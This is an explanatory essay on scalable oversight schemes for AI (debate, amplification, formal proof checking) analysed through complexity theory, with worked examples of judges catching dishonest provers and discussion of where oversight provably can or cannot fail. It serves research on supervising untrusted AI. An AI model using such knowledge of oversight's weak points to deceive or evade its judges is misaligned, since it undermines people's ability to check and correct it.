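# Why it is hard to prove that a scalable oversight scheme must fail

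## Debate, amplification and verification as computational problems

Scalable oversight is the supervision of an AI system on tasks that the supervisor could not do or check unaided. It is needed because developers train language models towards outputs that people grade highly or prefer in comparisons, which works only as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) warns that this may become difficult once AI systems match or exceed human abilities on a wide range of tasks. Cost can make this training impractical sooner. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts. Companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read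 a whole contract for one training label is far too expensive.

Several schemes aim to get more oversight from a small amount of trustworthy judgment. Each has a judge, a limited party (a person or a trusted program) that gives the verdict, and at least one prover, a powerful and untrusted party that argues for an answer. Complexity theorists call the judge the verifier. Whether such a scheme can work is partly a mathematical question: which problems can a weak machine decide with the help of a strong machine that may lie? Researchers in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or other resources they take to solve, have studied that question since the 1980s.

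### Three schemes

In a debate, two provers argue for opposite answers before the judge, and one wins exactly when the other loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the scheme, illustrates it with the choice of a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge follows a single line of objections, without anyone listing everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the February weather. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

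In amplification, the judge has no opponent to hear and answers a hard question by delegating easier subquestions to copies of the AI and combining their answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. One copy compares the usefulness of the designs, another compares their cost, another looks for risks, and each can split its task again (cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, for instance). The AI then learns to give the answers that the judge and the copies reached together, but without splitting up the question, and the improved AI serves as the helper in the next round. In the paper's experiments, a simple program replaced the judge. One task was to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items has run *k* times.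 The program only had to know that shuffling 2*k* times is the same as shuffling *k* times and then *k* times again. Across five tasks of this kind, the system learned from between 6,000 and 24,000 sample decompositions, while ordinary training required tens of millions of solved examples.

Proof checking gives the judge's role to a program. The prover writes its argument in a formal language, and a small trusted checker compares every step with the rules of logic. In November 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that Claude also wrote the paper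 and translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept such a theorem without following the argument, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did this for an AI-generated theorem from October 2026 about the speed of algorithms for logical formulas, and found the Lean statement correct, though for a weaker bound. Nobody knows how to write a claim like "this contract protects the client" in Lean, which is one reason for the interest in debate and amplification.

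### What the judge can do, and what a scheme must guarantee

To prove theorems about these schemes, researchers model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that the number of steps it takes on an *n*-bit question grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². For a 100-bit question, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, the number of possible 100-bit strings, has 31 digits. Such a judge can read the question and follow an argument of reasonable length, but it cannot try every possibility. Researchers lose little by considering only yes-or-no questions, since a longer answer can be broken into a series of them.

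A scheme needs two guarantees, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the correct answer is yes, an honest prover can get the judge to answer yes. Soundness means that if the correct answer is no, no dishonest prover can get the judge to answer yes. Neither is useful alone, because a judge could satisfy completeness by always answering yes, or soundness by always answering no.

In a debate, the opponent helps the judge catch lies. Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. In the definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, completeness requires a fixed honest strategy for Alice such that, whenever the answer is yes, the judge says yes with probability at least *c* against every possible Bob. Soundness requires an honest strategy for Bob such that, whenever the answer is no, the judge says yes with probability at most *s* against every possible Alice. Here *c* > ½ > *s*,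 and if nothing in the debate is random, *c* can be 1 and *s* can be 0. Debate is therefore sound only if a competent honest opponent is present. In a scheme with a single prover, the judge must catch every lie through its own questions.

### The complexity classes

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether one station on a railway map is reachable from another is in P. The problems in P are the ones the judge can solve alone.

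NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked efficiently. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the true-or-false variables in a formula can be set to make the whole formula true. For example, setting x and z to true proves that "(x or y) and (not x or z)" is satisfiable. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ settings to search, but a prover who has found one that works can give it to the judge, who checks it by substituting the values.

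coNP is the mirror image, the class of problems with short checkable proofs of no. Its standard example is unsatisfiability: is it the case that *no* setting works? For "(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x)" the answer is yes, as trying all four settings shows. If the answer is no, a single working setting proves it. But when a formula with a thousand variables is unsatisfiable, there may be no short way to prove that, and whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof in some proof system is the question whether NP equals coNP.

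PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes with at most *n* bits. There are exponentially many numbers to test, but a machine can test them one at a time and store only its place and the count so far. PSPACE contains P, NP and coNP, because a machine can try all possible short proofs in turn and reuse the same memory for each.

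A separation is a proof that one complexity class contains a problem that another does not. The most famous open separation is P ≠ NP. The question was still unsettled on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described what would be at stake if an AI resolved it.

Another way to measure difficulty is circuit size, the number of logic gates needed to compute a function on inputs of a given length. For example, the circuit "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)" checks whether exactly one of two bits is 1, using four gates (one "or", two "ands" and one "not"). A lower bound is a proof that a task needs at least a given amount of some resource. It is easy to prove that any function which depends on all *n* of its input bits needs at least *n* − 1 two-input gates, since each gate merges two wires into one. Counting shows that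 most functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But it is hard to prove a bound much above *n* − 1 for an explicit function, meaning one that somebody can actually describe. The best such bound cited in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) is only about 5*n* gates.

### Debate decides exactly PSPACE

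A polynomial-time judge alone can answer the questions in P. If one prover gives the judge a written argument, the judge can answer the questions in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters and a polynomial number of moves, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE.

The proof turns moves into quantifiers, the logician's "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀). Alice wants the judge to say yes and needs only one good move, so her turn is a "there exists". Bob wants a no, and Alice must survive whatever Bob does, so his turn is a "for all". Writing H for the judge's final check and *q* for the question, longer debates give longer formulas:

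| Moves | Alice can win if and only if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Bob | ∀y H(q, y) | coNP |
| Alice, Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| polynomially many, in turn | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

A formula with three variables is enough to see the game at work:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

Alice sets x, Bob sets y, Alice sets z, and the judge checks the three brackets. If Alice sets x = false, Bob can set y = false, which makes the first bracket false, and Alice loses. So she sets x = true, which makes the first bracket true whatever Bob does. The other two brackets are both true exactly when y and z differ, so Alice waits for Bob's choice of y and gives z the opposite value. She wins whichever value he chooses, so the formula is true.

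If Alice must instead choose z before Bob chooses y, the formula becomes ∃x ∃z ∀y with the same three brackets. Bob can then set y equal to her z. If both are true, the third bracket fails, and if both are false, the second fails. He wins whatever she chooses, so the new formula is false. In both games the honest side has a winning strategy, Alice when the formula is true (completeness) and Bob when it is false (soundness). The judge looks at only one of the 2ⁿ possible lines of play in a game with *n* variables.

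Every PSPACE problem can be put in this form. A machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, too many for the judge to retrace. So Alice states where the computation ends and what the machine's memory contained at the halfway point, and Bob says which half is wrong. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After a polynomial number of halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Alice's midpoints are the "there exists" moves, and Bob's choices are the "for all" moves.

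Irving and colleagues use the same trick to count primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Only the second count is false, so Bob challenges it. She then claims two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count for 8 to 11. She claims one prime in {8, 9} and one in {10, 11}, and Bob challenges the count for {8, 9}. She says that 9 is the prime, Bob challenges this, and the judge finds that 9 is 3 times 3. Whenever a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob can keep halving the range until a single number is left to check. For numbers of *n* bits, the debate takes about *n* challenges, while counting one by one takes 2ⁿ tests.

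The converse is easier to prove. A machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length by checking the lines of play one at a time, storing only the current line and a few notes about it. So debate with a polynomial-time judge decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. Amplification reaches the same class, since it splits each question into subquestions and splits those again, and running this recursion to polynomial depth also takes polynomial memory.

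The theorem describes an idealized game. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and the judge makes no errors in applying a procedure the debaters know. Later work on debaters with limited computing power ran into obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that no available party can locate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) adds that a winning strategy may exist even if no training process finds it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists the further assumptions that the two models have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them tells the truth. The halving trick also needs a deterministic computation, because a dishonest debater could otherwise choose random outcomes that each look plausible but are very improbable together. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and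 do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

### Oracles, or human judgment as a black box

So far the judge's check H has been a program that everyone can read. With a human judge, such as a lawyer, we can ask whether a clause is acceptable, but nobody can write out the judge's brain as a circuit. Theorists model this with an oracle, a black box that answers questions but cannot be inspected. An algorithm with an oracle can ask it a question at any point, such as "is clause 14 acceptable?", and receive the answer in one step. An oracle can also represent a database or the web.

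A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The theorem that NP is contained in PSPACE relativizes because the machine can still try all short proofs in turn, querying the oracle whenever checking a proof requires it. The debate theorem also relativizes, because the debaters still make the same alternating moves and the judge puts its few remaining queries to the oracle at the end.

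The 1992 theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of any true PSPACE statement, provided that the judge may toss coins and ask follow-up questions. The proof rewrites logic as arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x times y, and then tests the resulting polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. But a person who can say whether a clause is acceptable cannot say what the verdict would be if the clause had the value 17. The theorem does not relativize, meaning that it is false for some oracles, and adding a second debater restores the reach to PSPACE. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hold that an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety at all.

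### Many guarantees, few impossibility results

Researchers have continued to prove positive theorems since 2018. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, two debaters with polynomial computing power can justify any polynomial-time computation to a judge who consults human judgment only a constant number of times. They also formally verified a main part of the theory in Lean. Chen and colleagues removed the need for a second debater when the computation's result stays the same despite a few wrong oracle answers. Guan and colleagues made such single-prover schemes more efficient by letting the judge reset the AI to an earlier state and question it again. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* collects theorems of this type for debate, amplification and several related schemes. With optimal play, some variants can solve every problem that a computer can decide.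 None of the proofs in the catalogue sets an upper limit on what a scheme can do.

Few theorems show that a scheme must fail. The debate theorem does imply one limit, that debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, but PSPACE is so large that this excludes little anyone would want to ask. The clearest of the other results concern oracles, and show that a single prover cannot in general convince an efficient judge when the oracle is an arbitrary black box. There are few such results for problems inside PSPACE without an oracle, even though debate researchers can describe ways in which debate goes wrong. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for impossibility results as well as guarantees, and one of its open problems is to find a task that people want AI to do and on which a judge and prover provably cannot guarantee safety.

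## Why a proof of failure is usually a separation of complexity classes

To solve AISI's open problem, a researcher would have to prove that an AI can do some task and that the scheme cannot certify the answer. The AI must be able to do the task because a judge loses little by being unable to check an answer that no AI could find. If A is the set of yes-or-no problems that the AI can solve, and S is the set that the scheme decides correctly, then a failure of oversight is a problem in A that is not in S. Proving that such a problem exists separates A from S.

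A proof that oversight fails on a problem also proves that the judge cannot solve that problem alone. Let J be the set of problems that the judge can solve alone. S contains J, because the judge can always ignore the provers, so a problem outside S is also outside J. For a polynomial-time judge, J is P. If the problem is in PSPACE, the proof of failure would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which nobody has done.

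Every task that an AI could plausibly do is in PSPACE. A computer that runs for polynomial time can use only polynomial memory, and polynomial-time quantum computers cannot solve problems outside PSPACE either, as Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More*. Idealized debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, so it does not fail on any of these tasks. A proof of failure on these tasks must concern a weaker scheme, such as a single written argument, or a judge with less time.

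### One protocol, one kind of protocol, or any scheme at all

The weakest version of the claim "oversight fails" is that one particular protocol fails, which is often easy to prove. Suppose that, in the debate about the number of primes below 16, the judge tosses a coin to choose which half of the range to examine, instead of asking Bob. If Alice's total is false, she needs to give a false count for only one half, so each toss has an even chance of sending the judge to the half with the true count. After four tosses, the judge has caught her with probability 1/16. For numbers of *n* bits the probability is 1/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for 100-bit numbers. This proves that the protocol fails without separating any complexity classes.

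The coin argument does not prove the stronger claim that every protocol of a certain kind fails. For single-prover protocols with a coin-tossing judge, that claim is false, because the protocol behind IP = PSPACE lets the prover convince the judge of the number of primes. In this protocol, Alice has to describe her counts by low-degree polynomials. If her total is false, she has to give a false polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the judge almost always exposes the lie by testing hers at a random point.

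The two kinds of theorem have opposite forms:

- Positive: there is a protocol such that, for every question, the judge answers correctly.
- Negative: for every protocol, there is a question on which the judge answers wrongly.

Irving and colleagues needed to describe only one debate protocol, but a negative theorem about a kind of protocol has to cover every protocol of that kind, including those nobody has thought of. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, illustrates the difficulty with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all groups of 300. To prove that problems of this type have no efficient algorithm, a mathematician would have to show that a neural network fails with every possible setting of its weights, and also rule out every other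 efficient algorithm.

The negative form, however, requires only that each protocol fail on one question, and it may be a question that nobody would ask. *Computational Complexity* makes this point about P ≠ NP, which could be true even if existing programs solve all the cases people care about. A separation is therefore necessary for a failure theorem of this type, but it would not show that oversight fails in practice.

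To prove the strongest claim, that no scheme of any kind works, a theorist would first have to define what counts as a scheme. If the definition allows any arrangement between a polynomial-time judge and perfectly trained AIs, the claim is false for every problem that a computer can decide, because some forms of amplification can decide all of them. The claim could be true only if the definition also limits the AIs or their training.

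### What debate adds to a lone judge

A polynomial-time judge gains something from debate exactly when P ≠ PSPACE. If the two classes were equal, the judge could answer alone every question that a debate can settle. No one has proved that debate is useful, because a proof would have to show that the judge cannot answer some of these questions alone.

For short debates the requirement is even stricter. Suppose P = NP and only Alice's last move remains. Whether she has a winning move is an NP question, so the judge can work out the answer without her, and the debate can end one move earlier. The judge can then do without Bob's last move in the same way. Repeating this step removes every move from a ten-move debate, so the judge can answer alone. A proof that a ten-move debate ever helps would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

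The cuts do not work for longer debates. Each cut makes the judge slower, say from *n*² steps to *n*⁴ and then to *n*⁸. The running time is still polynomial after ten cuts, but not after *n* cuts. So a judge might need long debates even if P = NP, and P ≠ PSPACE is enough to prove that long debates help.

Irving and colleagues report that the best known algorithm for counting the primes of up to *n* bits takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, or about 10¹⁵ steps for 100 bits. With a debate, the judge needs about 100 challenges. This looks like an enormous gain, but there may be a polynomial-time algorithm that nobody has found. Prime counting belongs to #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of functions that count the short proofs of an NP problem. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) noted on 24 November that it is still unknown whether polynomial-time algorithms can compute the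 functions in #P. It also recalls a theorem by Toda, which implies that a judge who could compute all these functions could decide, without debaters, any debate that has a fixed number of moves. The proof of VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether such algorithms exist, because it concerns computations that only add and multiply, while a judge can also examine individual bits.

To show that debate beats a single written argument, one has to prove NP ≠ PSPACE. Suppose Alice wants to write down in advance how she would win. In the game ∃x ∀y ∃z from the previous section, Bob has one move, and Alice needs two lines, one that makes z false if y is true and one that makes z true if y is false. If Bob has 40 moves, she needs a line for each of his 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, about a trillion. In a debate, she only has to answer the sequence Bob plays.

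But a proof that Alice can win can be shorter than a full table of replies. In the small game, the rule "give z the opposite value of y" replaces both lines. If NP = PSPACE, every game of this kind that Alice can win has a short proof that she can, which the judge could read instead of holding a debate. Most complexity theorists think NP = PSPACE is very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

### Short debates and small memories

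Polynomial time can allow far more work than most human judges would do. Sorting a million names takes polynomial time, for example, but few judges would do it by hand. And if the AI and the judge both work in polynomial time, the classes P, NP and PSPACE don't capture any difference between them. To study a judge with little time, we can ask which questions can be settled by a debate much shorter than the question itself, with only one fact for the judge to check at the end.

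A short debate can settle whether a route connects two stations on a railway map with a million stations. Alice claims that there is a route and names the station halfway along it, and Bob says which half does not exist. Alice then names the middle of that half, and so on. A route without detours has fewer than a million hops, which is less than 2²⁰, so after 20 rounds the judge only has to check on the map whether the two remaining stations are the same or directly connected. Each station's number takes 20 bits and each of Bob's choices takes one, so the debate has 20 × 21 = 420 bits. If there is no route, at least one half is missing whichever station Alice names, so Bob always has a correct challenge.

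With *n* stations, the debate has about log *n* rounds, and Alice writes about log *n* bits in each round (logarithms are base 2). The debate therefore has about (log *n*)² bits.

The same debate works for every problem in L, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in logarithmic memory. Such an algorithm can reread the question as often as it likes, but its own memory holds only a fixed multiple of log *n* bits, enough for a few counters and place markers. The derivation has four steps:

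1. A complete snapshot of the machine (its memory, and the place where it is reading) takes *c* log *n* bits for some constant *c*. So there are at most *n*ᶜ different snapshots.
2. Treat each snapshot as a station, with a single line leading to the snapshot that follows it. The machine accepts exactly when a route leads from its starting snapshot to an accepting one.
3. A machine that returned to an earlier snapshot would repeat itself forever. So the route has fewer than *n*ᶜ hops, and *c* log *n* halvings reduce it to one.
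4. In each round Alice writes a snapshot of *c* log *n* bits and Bob writes one bit. The whole debate has *c*² log² *n* + *c* log *n* bits, and at the end the judge checks a single step of the machine, for which one bit of the question is enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch this halving for polynomial memory in their 2026 paper on debate and compare it to a procedure that Savitch used to save memory.

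Suppose someone proves that a problem in P has no debate of this form, however large the constant *c*. Then the problem is not in L, so the proof separates P from L. Whether P = L is another open question.

A natural candidate is circuit evaluation, the problem of deciding whether a given circuit outputs 1 on given input bits. An algorithm can compute the gates one after another, so the problem is in P. It is also among the hardest problems in P, in the sense that if it were in L, all of P would be. In the obvious debate, Alice and Bob trace their disagreement from the output back towards the input, one gate at a time. If a million gates form a chain, this can take a million moves, whereas the railway debate takes only a few hundred bits. It seems unlikely that the debaters could always skip most of the chain, but a proof that they cannot would show P ≠ L. This is so even though the task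 and the failure are both practical, since an AI can easily evaluate the circuit and the judge would not have time to follow the debate.

Recent results about memory have made debates look stronger. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists theorems that an internal OpenAI model had proved by October. One shows that tossing coins doesn't let machines with logarithmic memory solve any more problems, so short debates exist for the coin-tossing machines too. Another shows that a machine with a single tape for its data can do *t* steps of work in memory of about *t* to the power 2/5. By the halving argument, memory of *s* bits gives a debate of about *s*² bits, so any saving in memory shortens the debate. The new bound gives a debate of about *t* to the power 4/5 bits, which for ten billion steps is about 100 million bits, ignoring constant factors. Judging by its titles, the collection contains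 no separation between L, P, NP and PSPACE.

### Amplification, and a limit that moved

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sorted proposals for scalable oversight by the complexity class they reach. A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a polynomial-time strategy that ensures the right answer from any AI that is optimal under the scheme's training objective. The AI may use unlimited computing power.

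Hubinger first proved that amplification reaches PSPACE when the copies exchange only messages of polynomial length. The judge must predict how a machine's computation will end, given the machine's current state and memory. It works out one step, then passes the new state and memory to a copy as the next question. Each message must contain the whole memory, so the machine can use only a polynomial amount of memory.

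A correction from July 2020, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, showed that the same scheme (weak HCH is a name for this kind of amplification) reaches further, to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. It works by asking about the machine's memory one cell at a time. A typical question is "what state is the machine in at step *i*, and what symbol is it reading?" To answer, the judge asks the AI for the state and the nearby symbols at step *i* − 1, then applies the machine's rule once. Other questions are about the symbol a given number of cells away from the machine's current position. A number with *n* binary digits can name any of 2ⁿ steps or cells, so the questions stay short even when the memory is exponentially large.

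The AI's answers must be right up to the last step, by induction. The judge knows the machine's state at step 0. Training forces the AI to agree with the judge at every step, so if its answers about step *i* − 1 are right, those about step *i* are right too. An optimal AI makes no mistakes, though in practice a single mistake could make all the later answers wrong.

The judge and the AI are the same in both proofs, but the judge asks better questions in the second. PSPACE is therefore the limit of the first strategy but, unless PSPACE = EXP, not of amplification in general. The previous section's argument that amplification stays within PSPACE still holds if the questions are split only to polynomial depth. In the new proof, the chain of questions can be exponentially long.

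The limit on message length also matters. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that copies which must pass on all their information explicitly cannot sort a list of a million elements. With pointers, a copy can instead pass on a reference to the data, and the next copy looks up only the parts it needs. Amplification then reaches R, the class of all problems that a computer can decide.

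The corrected list also covers three related schemes. In market making, one AI predicts the judge's eventual opinion, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. In approval-based amplification, the judge uses the AI's help to score answers. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help the judge evaluate another AI. The last column of the table gives what one must prove to show that the scheme solves more than the judge could alone.

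| Scheme | Class it reaches | Separation that would show a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the judge | P | none, since the AI only copies the judge |
| Debate | PSPACE | P ≠ PSPACE (open) |
| Amplification without pointers, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making | EXP | P ≠ EXP (proved) |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP, where a yes answer may have an exponentially long proof | P ≠ NEXP (proved) |
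| Amplification or market making with pointers | R | P ≠ R (proved) |

Each class in the table contains those above it. Amplification and market making with pointers are provably stronger than debate, because some problems that a computer can decide need more than polynomial memory. Nobody knows whether the schemes in between are also stronger than debate. Showing that amplification without pointers can solve a problem in EXP that debate cannot requires proving PSPACE ≠ EXP, which is an open problem. For cross-examination, the corresponding open problem is PSPACE ≠ NEXP. So theorists can only partly rank these idealized schemes.

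### Failures that need no unproved assumption

The proved entries in the table come from the time hierarchy theorem, according to which a machine with sufficiently more time can solve more problems. The proof constructs a problem that no fast program can solve. Each question is the text of a program, *n* symbols long. The right answer is yes if this program, given its own text as input, outputs "no" within *n*³ steps. Otherwise the right answer is no.

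Suppose a program Q solves this problem in at most *n*² steps and is given its own text. If Q outputs "no", it has done so within the limit, so the right answer is yes. If Q outputs "yes", it has not output "no", so the right answer is no. Q is wrong either way, so no such program exists. A slower program can solve the problem by running the given program for *n*³ steps and checking whether it outputs "no", which takes fewer than, say, *n*⁵ steps. With a limit of 2ⁿ steps instead of *n*³, the same argument gives a problem in EXP that no polynomial-time program solves, which proves P ≠ EXP.

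PSPACE lies between P and EXP, so at least one of P ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ EXP must be true. For oversight, this means that debate helps a polynomial-time judge, or idealized amplification, even without pointers, can solve problems that debate cannot, or both. Nobody has proved either statement, but most theorists expect both to be true.

The space hierarchy theorem is the counterpart for memory, and it implies L ≠ PSPACE. This proves that debate lets a judge with logarithmic memory decide more problems. Alone, the judge can decide only problems in L, but with two debaters it can decide everything in PSPACE, because it can check a finished formula game bracket by bracket using only a few place markers.

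The hierarchy theorems are weaker evidence against oversight. They show that a judge limited to *n*² steps can't solve some problems that an AI can solve in *n*⁵ steps, but they assume the judge works alone. In a debate, Alice can write out the whole run of the program, Bob can point to a wrong step, and the judge only has to check that step.

There are also problems that no debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide. By the space hierarchy theorem, some problems need exponential memory, which puts them outside PSPACE, the class of problems such debates can decide. This negative result covers a whole kind of scheme and rests on no unproved assumption. But an AI could not solve these problems either. If a problem needs 2ⁿ bits of memory for an n-bit question, a 100-bit question needs about 10³⁰ bits.

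Limiting the length of debates does not produce a failure on a problem the AI can solve. If the debate and the judge's work may take only *n*² steps in total on a question of *n* bits, some problem that no such debate can decide is solvable within memory *n*³, and so lies in PSPACE. The proof works because the solver can simulate each debate and then give the opposite answer. But the solver has to search all of a debate's lines of play to find the winner, and there can be about 2 to the power *n*² of them, or 2¹⁰⁰ for a question of only ten bits.

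## How few questions a debate judge needs, and why more is hard to prove

A very long debate can still take little of the judge's time if the judge only has to read a few places in the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge has to read, because human time is usually one of the most expensive parts of oversight. The debate query complexity (DQC) of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge needs to read to decide it.

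A lower bound on DQC is a mild failure theorem, showing that no debate design lets the judge settle the question by reading fewer bits than the bound. Even such mild failures are hard to prove. For a million-bit question, the judge usually needs to read at least 20 bits. Until November 2026, proving that some efficiently solvable problem always takes six bits more than this minimum would have broken a circuit complexity record that had stood since 2002.

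### What DQC measures

Let *f* be a function that maps each *n*-bit question *x* to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and they take turns writing one bit each: a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on, up to aₖ, bₖ. Both know the question and have unlimited computing power. The judge applies a fixed rule H, which reads at most *r* bits in total, from the question, the transcript or both. What the judge has read so far can determine where to look next. The debate decides *f* if, for every question *x*,

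f(x) = 1 if and only if ∃a₁ ∀b₁ … ∃aₖ ∀bₖ H(x, a, b) = 1.

DQC(*f*) is the smallest *r* for which some number of rounds *k* and some rule H meet this condition. It is never more than *n*, because the judge can ignore the debaters and read the whole question.

This is the same alternating game as in the debate theorem, but the only thing counted is how much the judge looks at. The debaters can write as much as they like, and the judge can know the rule H, however complicated it is, without adding to the count.

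### Cross-examination

The main technique is cross-examination. One debater writes down every step of a computation, and the other points to a single step that is wrong.

Take the question whether an eight-bit string contains an odd number of ones. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, and seven such gates answer the question. Suppose the string is 10110010, which has four ones. The right answer is no, so Alice has to lie:

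| Gate | Its inputs | True value | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | bits 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | bits 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | bits 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | gates 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 (output) | gates 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 |

Bob writes 110, which is 6 in binary. The judge reads these three bits, then Alice's values for gate 6 and its two inputs, gates 3 and 4. Alice has written 0 for gate 6, 0 for gate 3 and 1 for gate 4. Gate 6 should output 1 because its inputs differ, so the judge answers no. The judge has read six bits, none of them from the string itself.

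Bob can expose Alice's lie wherever she puts it. If her output value is wrong, there is a first gate, in the order of the computation, whose value is wrong. The values she wrote for that gate's inputs are correct, so the gate's value contradicts them, and Bob can point there. If she admits that the output is 0, Bob points to the output gate and the judge answers no. When the right answer is yes, Alice writes the correct values, and every gate Bob might choose passes the check.

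In a circuit with *s* gates, Bob needs log *s* bits to point to a gate, rounded up to a whole number. The judge reads those bits and three more, which proves

DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3,

where the size is that of the smallest circuit for *f*. Six bits instead of eight is hardly a saving, but the gap grows quickly. For a string of a million bits, the odd-or-even question takes 999,999 exclusive-or gates. Bob's pointer then has 20 bits, and the judge reads 23.

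For shallow circuits, another debate can let the judge read slightly fewer bits than cross-examination does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted it from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson invented to study circuit depth. Suppose the circuit consists of "and" and "or" gates. The debaters start at the output. At an "or" gate, Alice points to an input that she says is 1, and at an "and" gate, Bob points to an input that he says is 0. After one move per layer they reach a bit of the question, which the judge checks. The judge reads all the moves and that one bit, so DQC is at most the depth of the circuit (its number of layers) plus 1. For example, the judge reads 21 bits if the circuit is a balanced tree with 2²⁰ inputs whose layers alternate between "and" and "or". But if a circuit is small and deep, with *n*² gates in *n* layers, the judge reads about *n* bits in this debate, compared with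 about 2 log *n* in cross-examination.

### At least log *n* bits

No debate can do much better than this on a question where every bit matters. The first place the judge looks is fixed. The second depends on one bit, so there are two possible places, then four for the third, and so on. A judge who reads *r* bits therefore has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ʳ − 1 places to look, counting every way the debate might go.

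If bit 17 of the question is not one of these places, flipping it does not change the game, so the same debater wins and the judge gives the same answer. When *f* depends on all *n* bits, every bit must therefore be among these places, so 2ʳ − 1 is at least *n* and *r* is greater than log *n*. For a million bits, *r* is at least 20. The judge therefore needs between 20 and 23 bits for the odd-or-even question, and exactly 21 for the alternating tree with 2²⁰ inputs.

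### Cross-examining the judge

Debaters can also cross-examine the judge's own reasoning. Take element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different, for a list of 32,768 words of 30 bits each. That makes 983,040 bits. Alice says that all the words differ, and the debate goes as follows:

1. Bob names two words that he says are equal (15 bits for each).
2. Alice names a position at which she says they differ (5 bits), and says which of the two words has the 1 there (1 bit).
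3. Bob says which of the two words she has described wrongly (1 bit).
4. The judge looks up the bit in question.

If all the words differ, Alice can name a real difference, and the bit the judge checks matches her description. If two words are equal, Bob names them, and Alice is wrong about one of them whatever she says. The judge reads 38 bits, 37 written by the debaters and one from the list.

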